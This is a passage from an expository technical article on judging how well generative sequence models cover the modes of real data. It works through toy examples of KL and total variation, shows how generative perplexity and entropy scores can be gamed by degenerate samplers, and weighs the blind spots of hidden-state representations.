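# Comparing generated sequences with real ones: distribution distances estimated from samples, and what they show about mode coverage

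## Sequences, samples and modes

A generative model of sequences is a computer program, usually a neural network, that produces strings of symbols at random, such as sentences made of words, proteins made of amino acids, or melodies made of notes. Developers train it on a large collection of real sequences. They want each generated sequence to look real, and the generated sequences together to be as varied as the real ones. A model that writes only football reports lacks variety, even if every report is flawless.

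Statisticians treat this as a comparison of two probability distributions. P is the distribution of real sequences, and Q is the distribution of sequences that the model produces. Nobody can write P down, and for many models, Q can't be computed either. Researchers therefore draw a sample from each and use the two samples to estimate the distance between the distributions. This sample-based distance can be small even when Q lacks something that P contains.

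### Distributions over sequences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. A distribution over sequences gives every finite string of tokens a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the probability P of a passage as its frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. A passage with high probability is therefore typical but not necessarily correct, and an ungrammatical sentence is rare rather than impossible.

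An autoregressive model, the prevailing kind, writes from left to right. It builds the probability of a sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_L out of next-token probabilities, by the chain rule:

Q(x₁, …, x_L) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · … · Q(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The vocabulary includes an end symbol, and the text stops when the model draws it. The symbol is needed because, if generation has a positive probability of never stopping, the probabilities of the finite strings sum to less than one.

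For example, suppose the real data contain only the strings AAA, BBB and CCC, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under P. An autoregressive model that fits P perfectly draws the first letter with those probabilities and then repeats it twice.

### Q belongs to the model and its sampler

A trained network supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure, the sampler, turns them into text. Pure sampling, which draws each token with exactly the network's probabilities, is the only rule that reproduces the fitted distribution, but it sometimes picks implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if such tokens hold 3% of the probability at every step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. The model then continues from the mistake. Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before sampling. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T,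 where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, usually 0.9 to 0.95.

In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of AAA, BBB and CCC from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Top-p sampling with p = 0.75 is worse because it removes CCC entirely, even though the network is perfect. AAA and BBB already have a combined probability of 0.8, so the sampler drops CCC and rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375.

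Diffusion language models depend on the sampler even more. They generate text by refining noise at all positions, step by step. In masked diffusion models, the text starts as a row of blanks, a network called the denoiser predicts the token for each blank, and a rule determines which blanks to fill at each step. Given three blanks in the toy case, a perfect denoiser predicts A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every position. If the sampler fills one blank at a time, the second and third letters match the first and the output distribution is P. If it fills all three at once, it draws the letters independently, so AAA, BBB and CCC make up 16% of the output (0.125 + 0.027 + 0.008) and the rest is strings like ABA that never occur in the data.

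Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at a realistic length in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*. They used OpenWebText, a standard collection of web pages, to build an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it, so they could compute the perfect denoiser exactly. They put that denoiser into four published samplers and generated texts of 1,024 tokens in 8 to 1,024 steps. With few steps, every sampler got the frequencies of neighbouring tokens badly wrong. For three samplers, the error faded only as the number of steps approached the length of the text, and for the fourth, LLaDA, it did not fade even then.

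One trained network can therefore produce a family of distributions, depending on the sampling settings. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, reversed the ranking of three diffusion models on a common score by varying their temperatures between 0.875 and 1. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, distinguish the model's own distribution from the sampler's output distribution, which also depends on the number of steps, the stopping rule and the final choice of tokens. Discarding empty or malformed outputs also changes the distribution being tested. From here on, Q is the distribution of outputs under the settings used.

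### Modes, coverage and collapse

In work on generative models, a mode is a kind of sequence that forms a recognisable group in the data, such as a topic, a genre or a protein family. In elementary statistics, the word means the single most probable outcome. The probability of a mode is the total probability of its members. Mode coverage is how closely each mode's probability under Q matches its probability under P. A mode is missing if P gives it positive probability and Q gives it none, or almost none. It is under-weighted if Q produces it, but too rarely. Collapse means that Q is concentrated on few sequences or few kinds of sequence.

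Under-weighting may well be the more common fault in current language models. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses, depending on the model. The figure was 12% in a collection of published human poems, though that collection holds only 1,442 poems and the comparison is rough. Yet every model also used at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs. The rare ones appeared so seldom that a reader of a few dozen poems would have thought they were missing.

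The same poems are evenly spread when grouped by topic, because the prompts asked for every topic equally often, but heavily concentrated when grouped by rhyme. Neither grouping is the true one, so a claim that a model "covers the modes" means little without a definition of the modes.

Collapse and poor quality are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. A model that writes bad sentences on every topic in the data has poor quality but good coverage. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the opposite case in language models trained by reinforcement learning, where the output narrows to a small region that earns high reward. Every output scores well, and the loss of coverage is visible only in properties of the whole collection.

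Memorisation is another distinct failure, although the literature uses the terms loosely. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026), on image generation, uses "mode collapse" roughly as above, to mean that a few plausible outcomes get most of the probability and other valid ones get too little. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) uses the same term for a model that puts almost all its probability on its training texts. But a model that replays its training set in the right proportions covers every topic in that set, though it produces nothing new.

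### Total variation and the two KL divergences

Now let a model for the toy data lose CCC and give the freed probability to AAA.

| String | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| BBB | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| CCC | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no sequence in common. It is also the largest difference in probability between P and Q over all sets of sequences, which in this example occurs for the set containing only CCC.

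The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the average. The reverse divergence averages over generated data:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log (Q(x)/P(x)) = 0.7 log (0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log (0.3/0.3) + 0 ≈ 0.24

with natural logarithms. The forward divergence averages over real data:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)) = 0.5 log (0.5/0.7) + 0.3 log (0.3/0.3) + 0.2 log (0.2/0) = ∞

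The last term is infinite because real data contain CCC and Q gives it no probability. In the reverse divergence, KL(Q||P), the same string contributes exactly zero, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models for variety, explains. Losing the mode still affects KL(Q||P) indirectly, because its probability moves to other strings and raises another term. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that when a model reproduces one of several non-overlapping modes perfectly and drops the others, the reverse divergence is exactly minus the logarithm of the kept mode's weight. For a model confined to one string, that is 0.69 for AAA, 1.20 for BBB and 1.61 for CCC, so minimising the reverse divergence selects AAA, the most common string. The same calculation applies when a model keeps several modes. If it drops a mode that makes up 1% of the data and is otherwise faithful, its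 reverse divergence is about 0.01.

The forward divergence is infinite here because the model gives CCC a probability of exactly zero. If the model gave CCC a probability of 0.001, taken from AAA, the forward divergence would be only 0.89. An infinite value also doesn't prove that a whole mode is missing. The memorising model above gives zero probability to every new real text, so its forward divergence is infinite even though it may cover every topic.

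By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This bound holds for both forward and reverse KL because total variation is symmetric, although *TMPO* presents it as a guarantee of coverage that comes with the forward direction. Only forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability on a mode goes to zero.

### Why whole sequences cannot be counted

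With only three possible strings, a thousand draws from P and a thousand from Q would be enough to estimate the distances. We could count each string, divide by a thousand, and put the frequencies into the formulas. This doesn't work for text because there are too many possible sequences. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,024, the number of sequences has more than 4,800 digits. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that virtually every text in a sample of 1,024 is unique. Two samples of real text from the same source would usually have no text in common, so their total variation distance, calculated from counts, would be 1, the largest possible value, even though both samples came from P.

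Counting exact duplicates can also miss problems in the samples. The samplers that Tang and colleagues tested never produced the same text twice, even where their token statistics were far off. Jiang and colleagues took one article, changed only names and numbers, and obtained 512 texts that agree in 986 of their 1,024 token positions. A count of exact duplicates shows no collapse there because all 512 texts are different.

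### Likelihood, where it exists

For an autoregressive model there is a way round counting. Evaluators take real texts that the model has not seen, called held-out texts, and compute the probability that the model gives them. The usual summary is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp (− total log-probability of the held-out texts / total number of tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Franca and Tong show that perplexity is a sound measure of fit because, for texts of L tokens, its logarithm is (H(P) + KL(P||Q))/L, where the entropy H(P) is the unpredictability of the real data and is the same for every model. Differences in perplexity between models therefore reflect only the forward divergence, KL(P||Q), which is sensitive to missing modes. This holds for pure sampling, but under top-p sampling a held-out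 text that contains even one deleted token has probability zero, which makes the perplexity infinite. Published figures therefore normally describe the untruncated model rather than the Q that users encounter.

Researchers usually can't compute the exact probability that a diffusion model assigns to a text. A masked diffusion model can reach the same text by filling the blanks in any order, and the text's probability is a sum over all those orders, more than 1,024 factorial of them for a text of 1,024 tokens. Researchers instead compute a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which gives an upper bound on the perplexity. *A Diffusion Model to Shrink Proteins While Maintaining Their Function* (2025) scores protein models by an ELBO-based perplexity.

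The gap between the bound and the true perplexity is unknown. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, note that it is small for masked diffusion and larger for models that corrupt text with random tokens, so a better figure may only reflect a tighter bound. The figure also depends on how the bound is calculated. Jiang and colleagues kept one trained model, LangFlow, fixed and shrank the noise scale of an auxiliary distribution used in the bound by 1%, and the reported perplexity rose from 34.7 to 37.4. If a diffusion model's bound lies below an autoregressive model's exact perplexity on the same texts, the diffusion model fits better, but a bound above that perplexity doesn't show which model fits better.

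Some diffusion models do have an exact likelihood. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) observed in *DUEL* that many masked models fill blanks by a deterministic rule, such as most confident position first, so only one order can lead to a given text. Replaying the rule with the true tokens and adding up their log-probabilities gives the text's exact log-likelihood. For MDLM, a masked model trained on OpenWebText, the bound on perplexity was 22.98 and the exact figure was 21.86, compared with 17.54 for a similar autoregressive model. The bound assumes that blanks are filled in random order, so the first two figures describe different samplers, and the gap between them is not due only to looseness in the bound. The method does not work for samplers that pick positions at random, or for models that diffuse in a continuous space. Kornhardt and colleagues report that some of these continuous models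 do not even have a valid bound.

Sample-based distances are useful because every one of these models can be sampled, under whatever settings its users choose. But these distances are limited in what they can establish. If Q gave CCC a probability of one in a million instead of zero, a thousand generated strings would still contain no CCC 99.9% of the time, and no calculation on those strings could distinguish the two models.

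## Why scoring texts one at a time misses collapse

A thousand generated strings are enough to show that a model generates only AAA. Evaluators lose even this information when they score each string separately and report the average, as in much of the published work on text generation.

### Averages reward repetition

Let s(x) be the score of a text x, for example a human rating or the verdict of a language model that acts as a judge. The argument needs two premises: the score of a text depends on that text alone, and the evaluator reports the average over the sample. The expected result is then

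Σ Q(x) s(x) ≤ max s(x)

The sum is linear in Q, so if a model moves 1% of its probability from text x to text y, the sum changes by 0.01 × (s(y) − s(x)), however often the model already writes y. A model can therefore maximize the sum by writing the best-scoring text every time.

Franca and Tong point out that this applies to any judge, human or machine, who reads one text at a time. Comparing texts in pairs doesn't help if the opponents stay fixed, because the chance that x beats a randomly chosen opponent is itself a score of x. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) notes a similar problem in human studies, where people rate texts singly or in pairs and nobody measures diversity. BLEU, an older score, has the same problem. It is roughly the share of a text's short word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts, so a generator that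 repeats one sentence from the references gets 100%, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes.

Scoring texts one at a time has misled researchers before. Early papers on text GANs (generators trained to fool a second network) reported only quality scores, according to *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2020). *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) recounts that when other researchers also measured diversity, ordinary likelihood training beat the GANs.

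### Generative perplexity

The standard single-text score for diffusion language models is generative perplexity. Since the ordinary perplexity of these models is usually out of reach, researchers reverse the roles. They take a fixed outside model R, typically GPT-2-large, and measure how well it predicts the generated text. For texts of L tokens,

log (generative perplexity) = − (1/L) Σ Q(x) log R(x)

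Since −log R(x) equals −log Q(x) + log (Q(x)/R(x)), the sum splits into two parts:

log (generative perplexity) = (H(Q) + KL(Q||R)) / L

This score includes H(Q), the entropy of the model under test, where ordinary perplexity has the fixed entropy H(P). A model can lower H(Q) just by producing less variety.

To illustrate this with the toy data, we assume the scoring model is perfect, so R = P, and leave out the division by L. The values below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

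| Model | Probabilities of AAA, BBB, CCC | Entropy of Q | KL divergence from Q to P | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Without CCC | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Always AAA | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always CCC | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The faithful model scores worse than the one that dropped CCC, which scores worse than the one that only writes AAA. A better scoring model wouldn't help, because R is already perfect. Franca and Tong's claim that both parts of the formula favour concentrated output is too strong, because the divergence rises from 0 to 0.69 as the model collapses onto AAA. The score still improves because the entropy falls by more. The last row shows that collapse improves the score only if the model collapses onto something predictable.

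Pynadath and colleagues calculate that if the divergence stays fixed and the entropy drops by δ nats per token, generative perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. An entropy drop of 0.1 nats per token therefore improves the score by about 10%.

Papers also compute perplexity differently. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) averages the log-probabilities over all texts and then exponentiates, while *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the perplexities of the individual texts. On the same sample, the second method gives a figure at least as high as the first. Repetition improves the score under both methods.

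### Word lists that score like real text

Franca and Tong built four samplers to test how far the score can diverge from quality. The samplers involve no training and use only counts of common tokens or phrases in the training texts.

- Top-64 draws every token independently from the 64 most common ones.
- Mirror-5000 draws half a text in this way from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies that half to make the rest.
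- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when the list runs out. Every output is identical.
- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common.

Each sampler generated 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens, and GPT-2-large scored them. The last column gives the average word entropy within a text, which is usually reported alongside generative perplexity.

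| Source | Generative perplexity | Within-text entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |

None of the four samplers produces a readable paragraph, yet all of them score within the range of the twelve trained models in the same test, 19.3 to 110.5. On LM1B, a collection of short news texts, a list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than real text, which scored 56.9.

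Periodic-400 always produces the same text, and that text is gibberish. GPT-2-large assigns it high probability, presumably because it can copy the list after it first appears. A better measure of text quality would give the list a low score, but it would still give the highest score to a model that repeated one good article.

### Adding word entropy

Researchers report within-text entropy because repetitive texts get low generative perplexity. They count how often each token occurs in a text, turn the counts into frequencies p, compute −Σ p log p, and average over texts. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of zero.

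The check flags Top-64 and Phrase bank, which have lower entropies than all the trained models. It might also flag Periodic-400, since Pynadath and colleagues suggest 5.21 to 5.66 nats as a reasonable range for this kind of text. But Franca and Tong also tried shorter lists, and those with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 had generative perplexities of 4.73 to 7.14, far below that of real text.

In the toy data, average within-text entropy cannot detect collapse across texts. AAA, BBB and CCC each repeat a single letter, so each has an entropy of zero. The average is therefore zero for the faithful model, for the model that only writes AAA, and for every other mixture of the three.

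Pynadath and colleagues offer the best defence of the pair. By the decomposition above, subtracting H(Q) from the cross-entropy of Q under R leaves KL(Q||R), which is a divergence. They use within-text entropy as a stand-in for H(Q), vary each model's temperature, and compare models at equal entropy. This comparison requires that the model with the higher within-text entropy also has the higher H(Q). They argue that within-text entropy approximates the average entropy at each position in the text, which gives an upper bound on H(Q). The approximation fails for Periodic-400, where within-text entropy is 5.93 and the entropy at every position is zero. A higher upper bound also does not guarantee a higher H(Q). Even with a perfect stand-in, the method would measure the reverse divergence, which hardly changes when a model drops a rare mode.

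Jiang and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any probability distribution over a finite set of equally long texts, there is a distribution on at most three of those texts with exactly the same generative perplexity and average within-text entropy.

The proof treats each text as a point in a plane. One coordinate is its loss, meaning its negative log-probability per token under R, and the other is its entropy. The collection's two scores depend only on the weighted average of these points. Suppose there are four texts:

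| Text | Loss | Entropy | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| B | 3.5 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| C | 3.0 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| D | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.25 | 0 |

D's coordinates are a quarter of A's plus a quarter of B's plus half of C's. We can therefore delete D and divide its probability among A, B and C in those proportions. The average loss remains 3.0 (a generative perplexity of about 20), and the average entropy remains 5.35.

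The same trick works for larger collections. A change to the probabilities must preserve their total, the average loss and the average entropy. These constraints are three linear equations, so with more than three texts we can always change the probabilities and still satisfy them. We push the change until one probability reaches zero, drop that text, and repeat until at most three texts are left. A larger sample doesn't help detect this collapse, since it only measures the same two averages more precisely. More scores don't help much either. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* adds a grammar score to loss and entropy, but four texts can still match all three averages.

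In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) proved that the best achievable scores lie on the edge of the region that the points span, and that each stretch of this edge joins two texts. So if developers minimise generative perplexity while keeping entropy above some floor, a model with only two outputs can do as well as any other.

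These results show how much collapse the scores can miss, though a real model need not collapse that far. But Franca and Tong found that the outputs of one trained model, CoBit-M, became more alike as they increased the number of sampling steps, while its generative perplexity improved.

### Checks across outputs

Several checks compare the outputs with each other, which takes them outside the linearity argument. Each can detect some kinds of collapse.

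Self-BLEU computes the BLEU score of each output with the other outputs as references, then averages the scores. High values mean that the outputs share many phrases. Periodic-400 scores 1.000, against 0.050 for real text. But Mirror-5000 scores 0.053, because its repetition is within texts, not between them. Random words get an excellent Self-BLEU, as *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* points out, and a model that endlessly rewords one story could also do well, since the score measures only wording. The score also depends on the number of references, and the computation grows with the square of the sample size, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls intractable for large collections. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports a bug in the official code, which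 compared outputs with texts from the same set only the first time it ran.

Pairing Self-BLEU with BLEU, as many papers did, can also reward copying. Li and colleagues built a model that copies random sentences from the reference set and mixes in some random tokens. The copied sentences raise its BLEU, and the random tokens lower its Self-BLEU. When its Self-BLEU matched that of fresh real sentences, its BLEU was higher than theirs by 0.16 on image captions and 0.21 on news, so a model that fitted P perfectly would score worse than the copying model.

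Position-wise entropy measures how much the token at each position varies across outputs, averaged over positions. It is zero for Periodic-400, and multiplied by L it gives an upper limit on H(Q). That limit can be very loose. For example, suppose a model always outputs the same 1,024-token article, but starts at a random token and wraps around at the end. H(Q) is then at most log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, but each position varies as much as the tokens within the article do, so the limit is more than 5,000 nats for an ordinary article. Franca and Tong tried dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy. This removed the reward for repeating one text, but Mirror-5000 then scored better than every trained model, because the correction rewards any dependence between positions in a text, including plain copying.

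H(Q) cannot be estimated directly from a sample. If a sample contains 1,024 different texts, their frequencies give an entropy of log 1,024, whether the model can write two thousand texts or two trillion. Franca and Tong cite theorems showing that no estimator can avoid this problem without strong assumptions about the structure of the texts.

Duplicate rates detect only very severe collapse. If a model chose among just ten million texts with equal probability, a sample of 1,024 would contain no duplicates about 95% of the time. Small edits also hide duplicates, as with the 512 versions of one article in the previous section, though near-duplicate detection finds these. Jiang and colleagues also propose pooling the tokens of all outputs, computing the entropy of the pool, and subtracting the average within-text entropy. The result is 1.03 for the faithful toy model and zero for the one that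 only writes AAA. It is also zero for any set of texts that use the same words in a different order.

In Amin and colleagues' GroupEval, a language-model judge reads eight outputs from one generator, rates the quality of each, and sorts them by content. The diversity score runs from 0 to 10, and a generator that can produce only two different outputs can't score above 3.3. They used it on MDLM, the masked diffusion model from the previous section, after making its sampling slightly less random. Within-text entropy fell by 0.44 to 0.62 nats, which would normally count as lost variety, but the diversity score rose at every number of steps. Four other judges mostly agreed, though nobody has checked the sorting thoroughly against human readers. A group of eight can also be too small to reveal missing topics. If a model covered only 50 of 1,000 equally common topics, all eight outputs would still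 be on different topics 55% of the time.

All these checks use only Q. If a model replaces CCC with DDD, a string that never occurs in the data, Q is exactly as varied as P and gets the same value as P on every purely statistical check here. These checks can reveal collapse, but an evaluator has to compare the outputs with real data to find a missing mode.

### What single-text scores are good for

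Single-text scores are still useful for measuring quality, which is all they were meant to do. Someone who wants to know how often a model writes nonsense needs an average over outputs. Some tasks also don't call for much diversity, as the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes. Franca and Tong recommend using ratings by language-model judges alongside measures of diversity. Three of their four judges ranked all the training-free samplers below every trained model. The fourth often rated both texts in a pair as poor and declared a tie.

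The study's best judge, Nemotron, agreed fairly well with human raters (rank correlation 0.67). But the human evidence is thin. Nine people made 300 usable comparisons of 35-word openings, and they rated two of the models above real text.

Generative perplexity is questionable even as a measure of quality. Amin and colleagues compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model designed to need fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower, but the main GroupEval judge rated MDLM's texts higher in seven of eight comparisons and rated the two models equal in the other. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible text, which probably made its outputs easier to predict.

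## Turning sequences into something measurable

To find a missing mode, an evaluator has to compare generated texts with real ones, but the two samples will almost never have a text in common. The comparison needs a rule for how similar two different texts are. Every practical distance gets this rule from a representation T, which maps each sequence to a vector or a set of vectors, or each pair of sequences to a number called the kernel value. Two football reports can then be close even if they share no sentence. But if T ignores some difference between texts, no distance computed from its output can detect that difference.

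### What a map can hide

For one large family of distances, there is a theorem about this loss. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, t log t gives the forward KL divergence, and −log t gives the reverse one. Let P_T and Q_T be the distributions of T(x) when x comes from P and from Q. The data-processing inequality, which Franca and Tong apply to text evaluation, is

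D_f(P_T||Q_T) ≤ D_f(P||Q)

When T sends several sequences to the same point, the ratio of probabilities at that point is an average of their separate ratios, weighted by Q. Since f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Merging sequences can therefore shrink the divergence but can't increase it.

Take the toy model that dropped CCC and gave its probability to AAA:

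| Map | P after the map | Q after the map | Total variation | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three strings apart | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.2 | ∞ |
| Merges BBB and CCC | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.087 |
| Merges AAA and CCC | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the loss of CCC can't be detected at any sample size, because the two mapped distributions are identical. In the second row, the evaluator can detect that the merged group has lost weight, but not that one of its members is gone. The forward divergence also falls from infinity to 0.087, so it is no longer especially sensitive to missing modes.

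The inequality does not hold for every feature-space distance, so Franca and Tong's claim that such distances in general only lower-bound the true divergence is too broad. Multiplying every vector by ten, for example, increases a transport distance tenfold but leaves the divergence between P and Q unchanged. Every distance is still zero if P_T equals Q_T. The inequality also applies to exact distributions, not to estimates. Without a map, counting gives a total variation of 1 between two samples of real text, although the true value is 0. A coarser map reduces this error because more texts share a point, but it also merges more modes.

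### Substring counts and edit distance

The simplest representation counts short substrings. AAA contains the pair AA twice, while AAB contains AA once and AB once. The cosine similarity of these counts is 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71. AAA and BBB have no pair in common, so their similarity is 0. Researchers call this kind of similarity a string kernel. Pair counts can't distinguish some strings. For example, AABA and ABAA both contain AA, AB and BA once each, so distinguishing them requires counting longer substrings.

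Franca and Tong use substrings of three to five characters, which reflect spelling, vocabulary and, through vocabulary, topic, but hardly depend on sentence order. Their kernel distance to real OpenWebText was lower for Mirror-5000 (0.214), the sampler that writes random common words and then copies them, than for the trained models FMLM (0.257) and CoBit-M (0.341). A distance based on handcrafted features of entities and discourse was much higher for Mirror-5000 (11.2) than for any trained model (at most 2.5).

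They also propose a divergence that needs no neural network. They fit one compression program to real texts and another to generated texts, then measure how many extra bits each program needs to compress the other kind of text. But each program predicts the next bit from at most the previous 20 bits, about two and a half English letters, so texts that make no sense beyond the level of a word can still score well.

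String kernels don't have to be this limited. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (Glaser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) compares proteins of any length and gives a condition, universality, under which its kernel distance is zero only if the model and the data agree. Roughly, a kernel is universal if weighted sums of its similarities can approximate any well-behaved function of the sequence, including one that is large on a missing mode and small elsewhere. Universal kernels on sequences exist, but universality doesn't guarantee that the distance will be large enough to measure when a particular mode is missing.

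Edit distance compares two sequences directly by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, so AAA and AAB are one edit apart. Alignment scores for proteins work similarly, but usually penalize swaps between chemically similar amino acids less. Edit distance is zero only for identical sequences, but it can still be a poor measure of whether two texts are of the same kind. ABCDEF and DEFABC are six edits apart, the maximum for strings of six letters, although they share four of their five letter pairs. Turning one football report into an unrelated one can take about as many edits as turning it into a recipe.

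Edit distance is also slow. The standard method needs about a million steps to compare two texts of 1,024 tokens. With 1,024 texts in each sample, comparing every real text with every generated one takes about a trillion steps.

### The last hidden state

Most evaluators of text use a language model as the encoder, the network that computes the representation. At each token, the model computes a vector called a hidden state, which has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2-large. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so each hidden state depends on its own token and all earlier ones, and the last depends on the whole text. For "the match ended in a draw", the evaluator keeps only the hidden state at "draw".

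Developers train the model to predict the next token from this vector, and the most recent words usually matter most for that prediction. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested whether the vector neglects the beginning of a text. They split 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each into two sets and replaced ten consecutive tokens in every paragraph of one set with random ones. They then compared the sets using MAUVE, a score based on clusters of such vectors, where 1 means no difference was found.

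| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2, the score hardly changed unless the damage was at the end. With RoBERTa, a model that reads in both directions, the score fell sharply in all three cases. He and colleagues also found that GPT-2-large relies mostly on recent tokens when it computes a state, while RoBERTa relies heavily on particular tokens wherever they are. This fits the result, though they did not test whether it is the cause.

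Kornhardt and colleagues found the same pattern with a different distance, so the weakness comes from the representation, not from MAUVE. Their transport distance between last states was 0.97 for undamaged texts, 2.55 with random tokens at the beginning and 23.92 with random tokens at the end. Early damage is measurable, but late damage raised the distance 14.5 times as much.

The reverse problem is that trivial differences at the end of a text can dominate the score. Kornhardt and colleagues compared two sizes of the diffusion model ELF, whose MAUVE scores were 0.168 apart. When they cut the last eight tokens from every text, real and generated, the gap shrank to 0.024, so most of the apparent difference came from how the models' texts ended.

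### Averages and clouds

An evaluator can instead average the hidden states at all positions into one vector per text, which is called mean pooling. Two texts get the same vector whenever their states have equal averages, however differently those states are spread. For example, if each state were a single number, a text with states 1 and 3 and a text with states 2 and 2 would both average to 2.

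Exact ties are probably rare in practice, and averages react to many changes. Kornhardt and colleagues altered real texts in ten ways, such as shuffling words or moving phrases, and a transport distance between averages rose to between 2.1 and 10.7 times its value for unaltered texts. Mean pooling caused a different problem with MAUVE. When they inserted one stray marker for every ten words, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.06, and with one marker per word it was 0.01. Because the score was already near its minimum at the lower rate, it could hardly distinguish slightly damaged texts from badly damaged ones.

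The fullest of these representations keeps the whole cloud of hidden states, so the two small texts above become the different sets {1, 3} and {2, 2}. Kornhardt and colleagues' distance, SOL, compares two collections of clouds by optimal transport. A cloud doesn't record the order of its points, but word order still affects it because each state depends on the tokens before it. Relative to unaltered texts, SOL was more sensitive than the distance between averages to nine of the ten alterations, all except the one that repeated some passages and deleted others.

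Clouds have a positional bias too, and with left-to-right models it favours the beginning. An early edit changes every later state, while an edit at the end changes only a few. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 20% of the tokens within the first or last 5% of each text and measured the increase in SOL:

| Encoder | Reading direction | Shuffled at the start | Shuffled at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
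| GPT-2-large | Left to right | +52% | +1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Left to right | +135% | +5% |
| Dream-7B | Both | +80% | +85% |

They also tried giving OLMo each text twice in a row and keeping only the states from the second copy, where every state depends on the full text. This reversed the bias. In a similar test with random replacements, damage at the end raised SOL by 118% and damage at the start by 59%. They recommend Dream, partly because it treats positions more evenly.

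Jiang and colleagues combine the cloud of a text's states with its last state. They project the states onto 128 random directions, sort the values along each direction, and average them within 64 equal slices, which gives 8,192 numbers per text. In the squared distance between two texts, they weight these numbers by three quarters and the last state by one quarter.

They caution that a small distance means agreement only "in the retained representation". For example, an encoder that cuts off long texts misses any change after the cut. Franca and Tong's MAUVE evaluation has this limitation because it computes features from at most 512 tokens per text, while their OpenWebText samples are 1,024 tokens long. A model whose texts became incoherent halfway through could still have scored well.

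### Different states can still be too close

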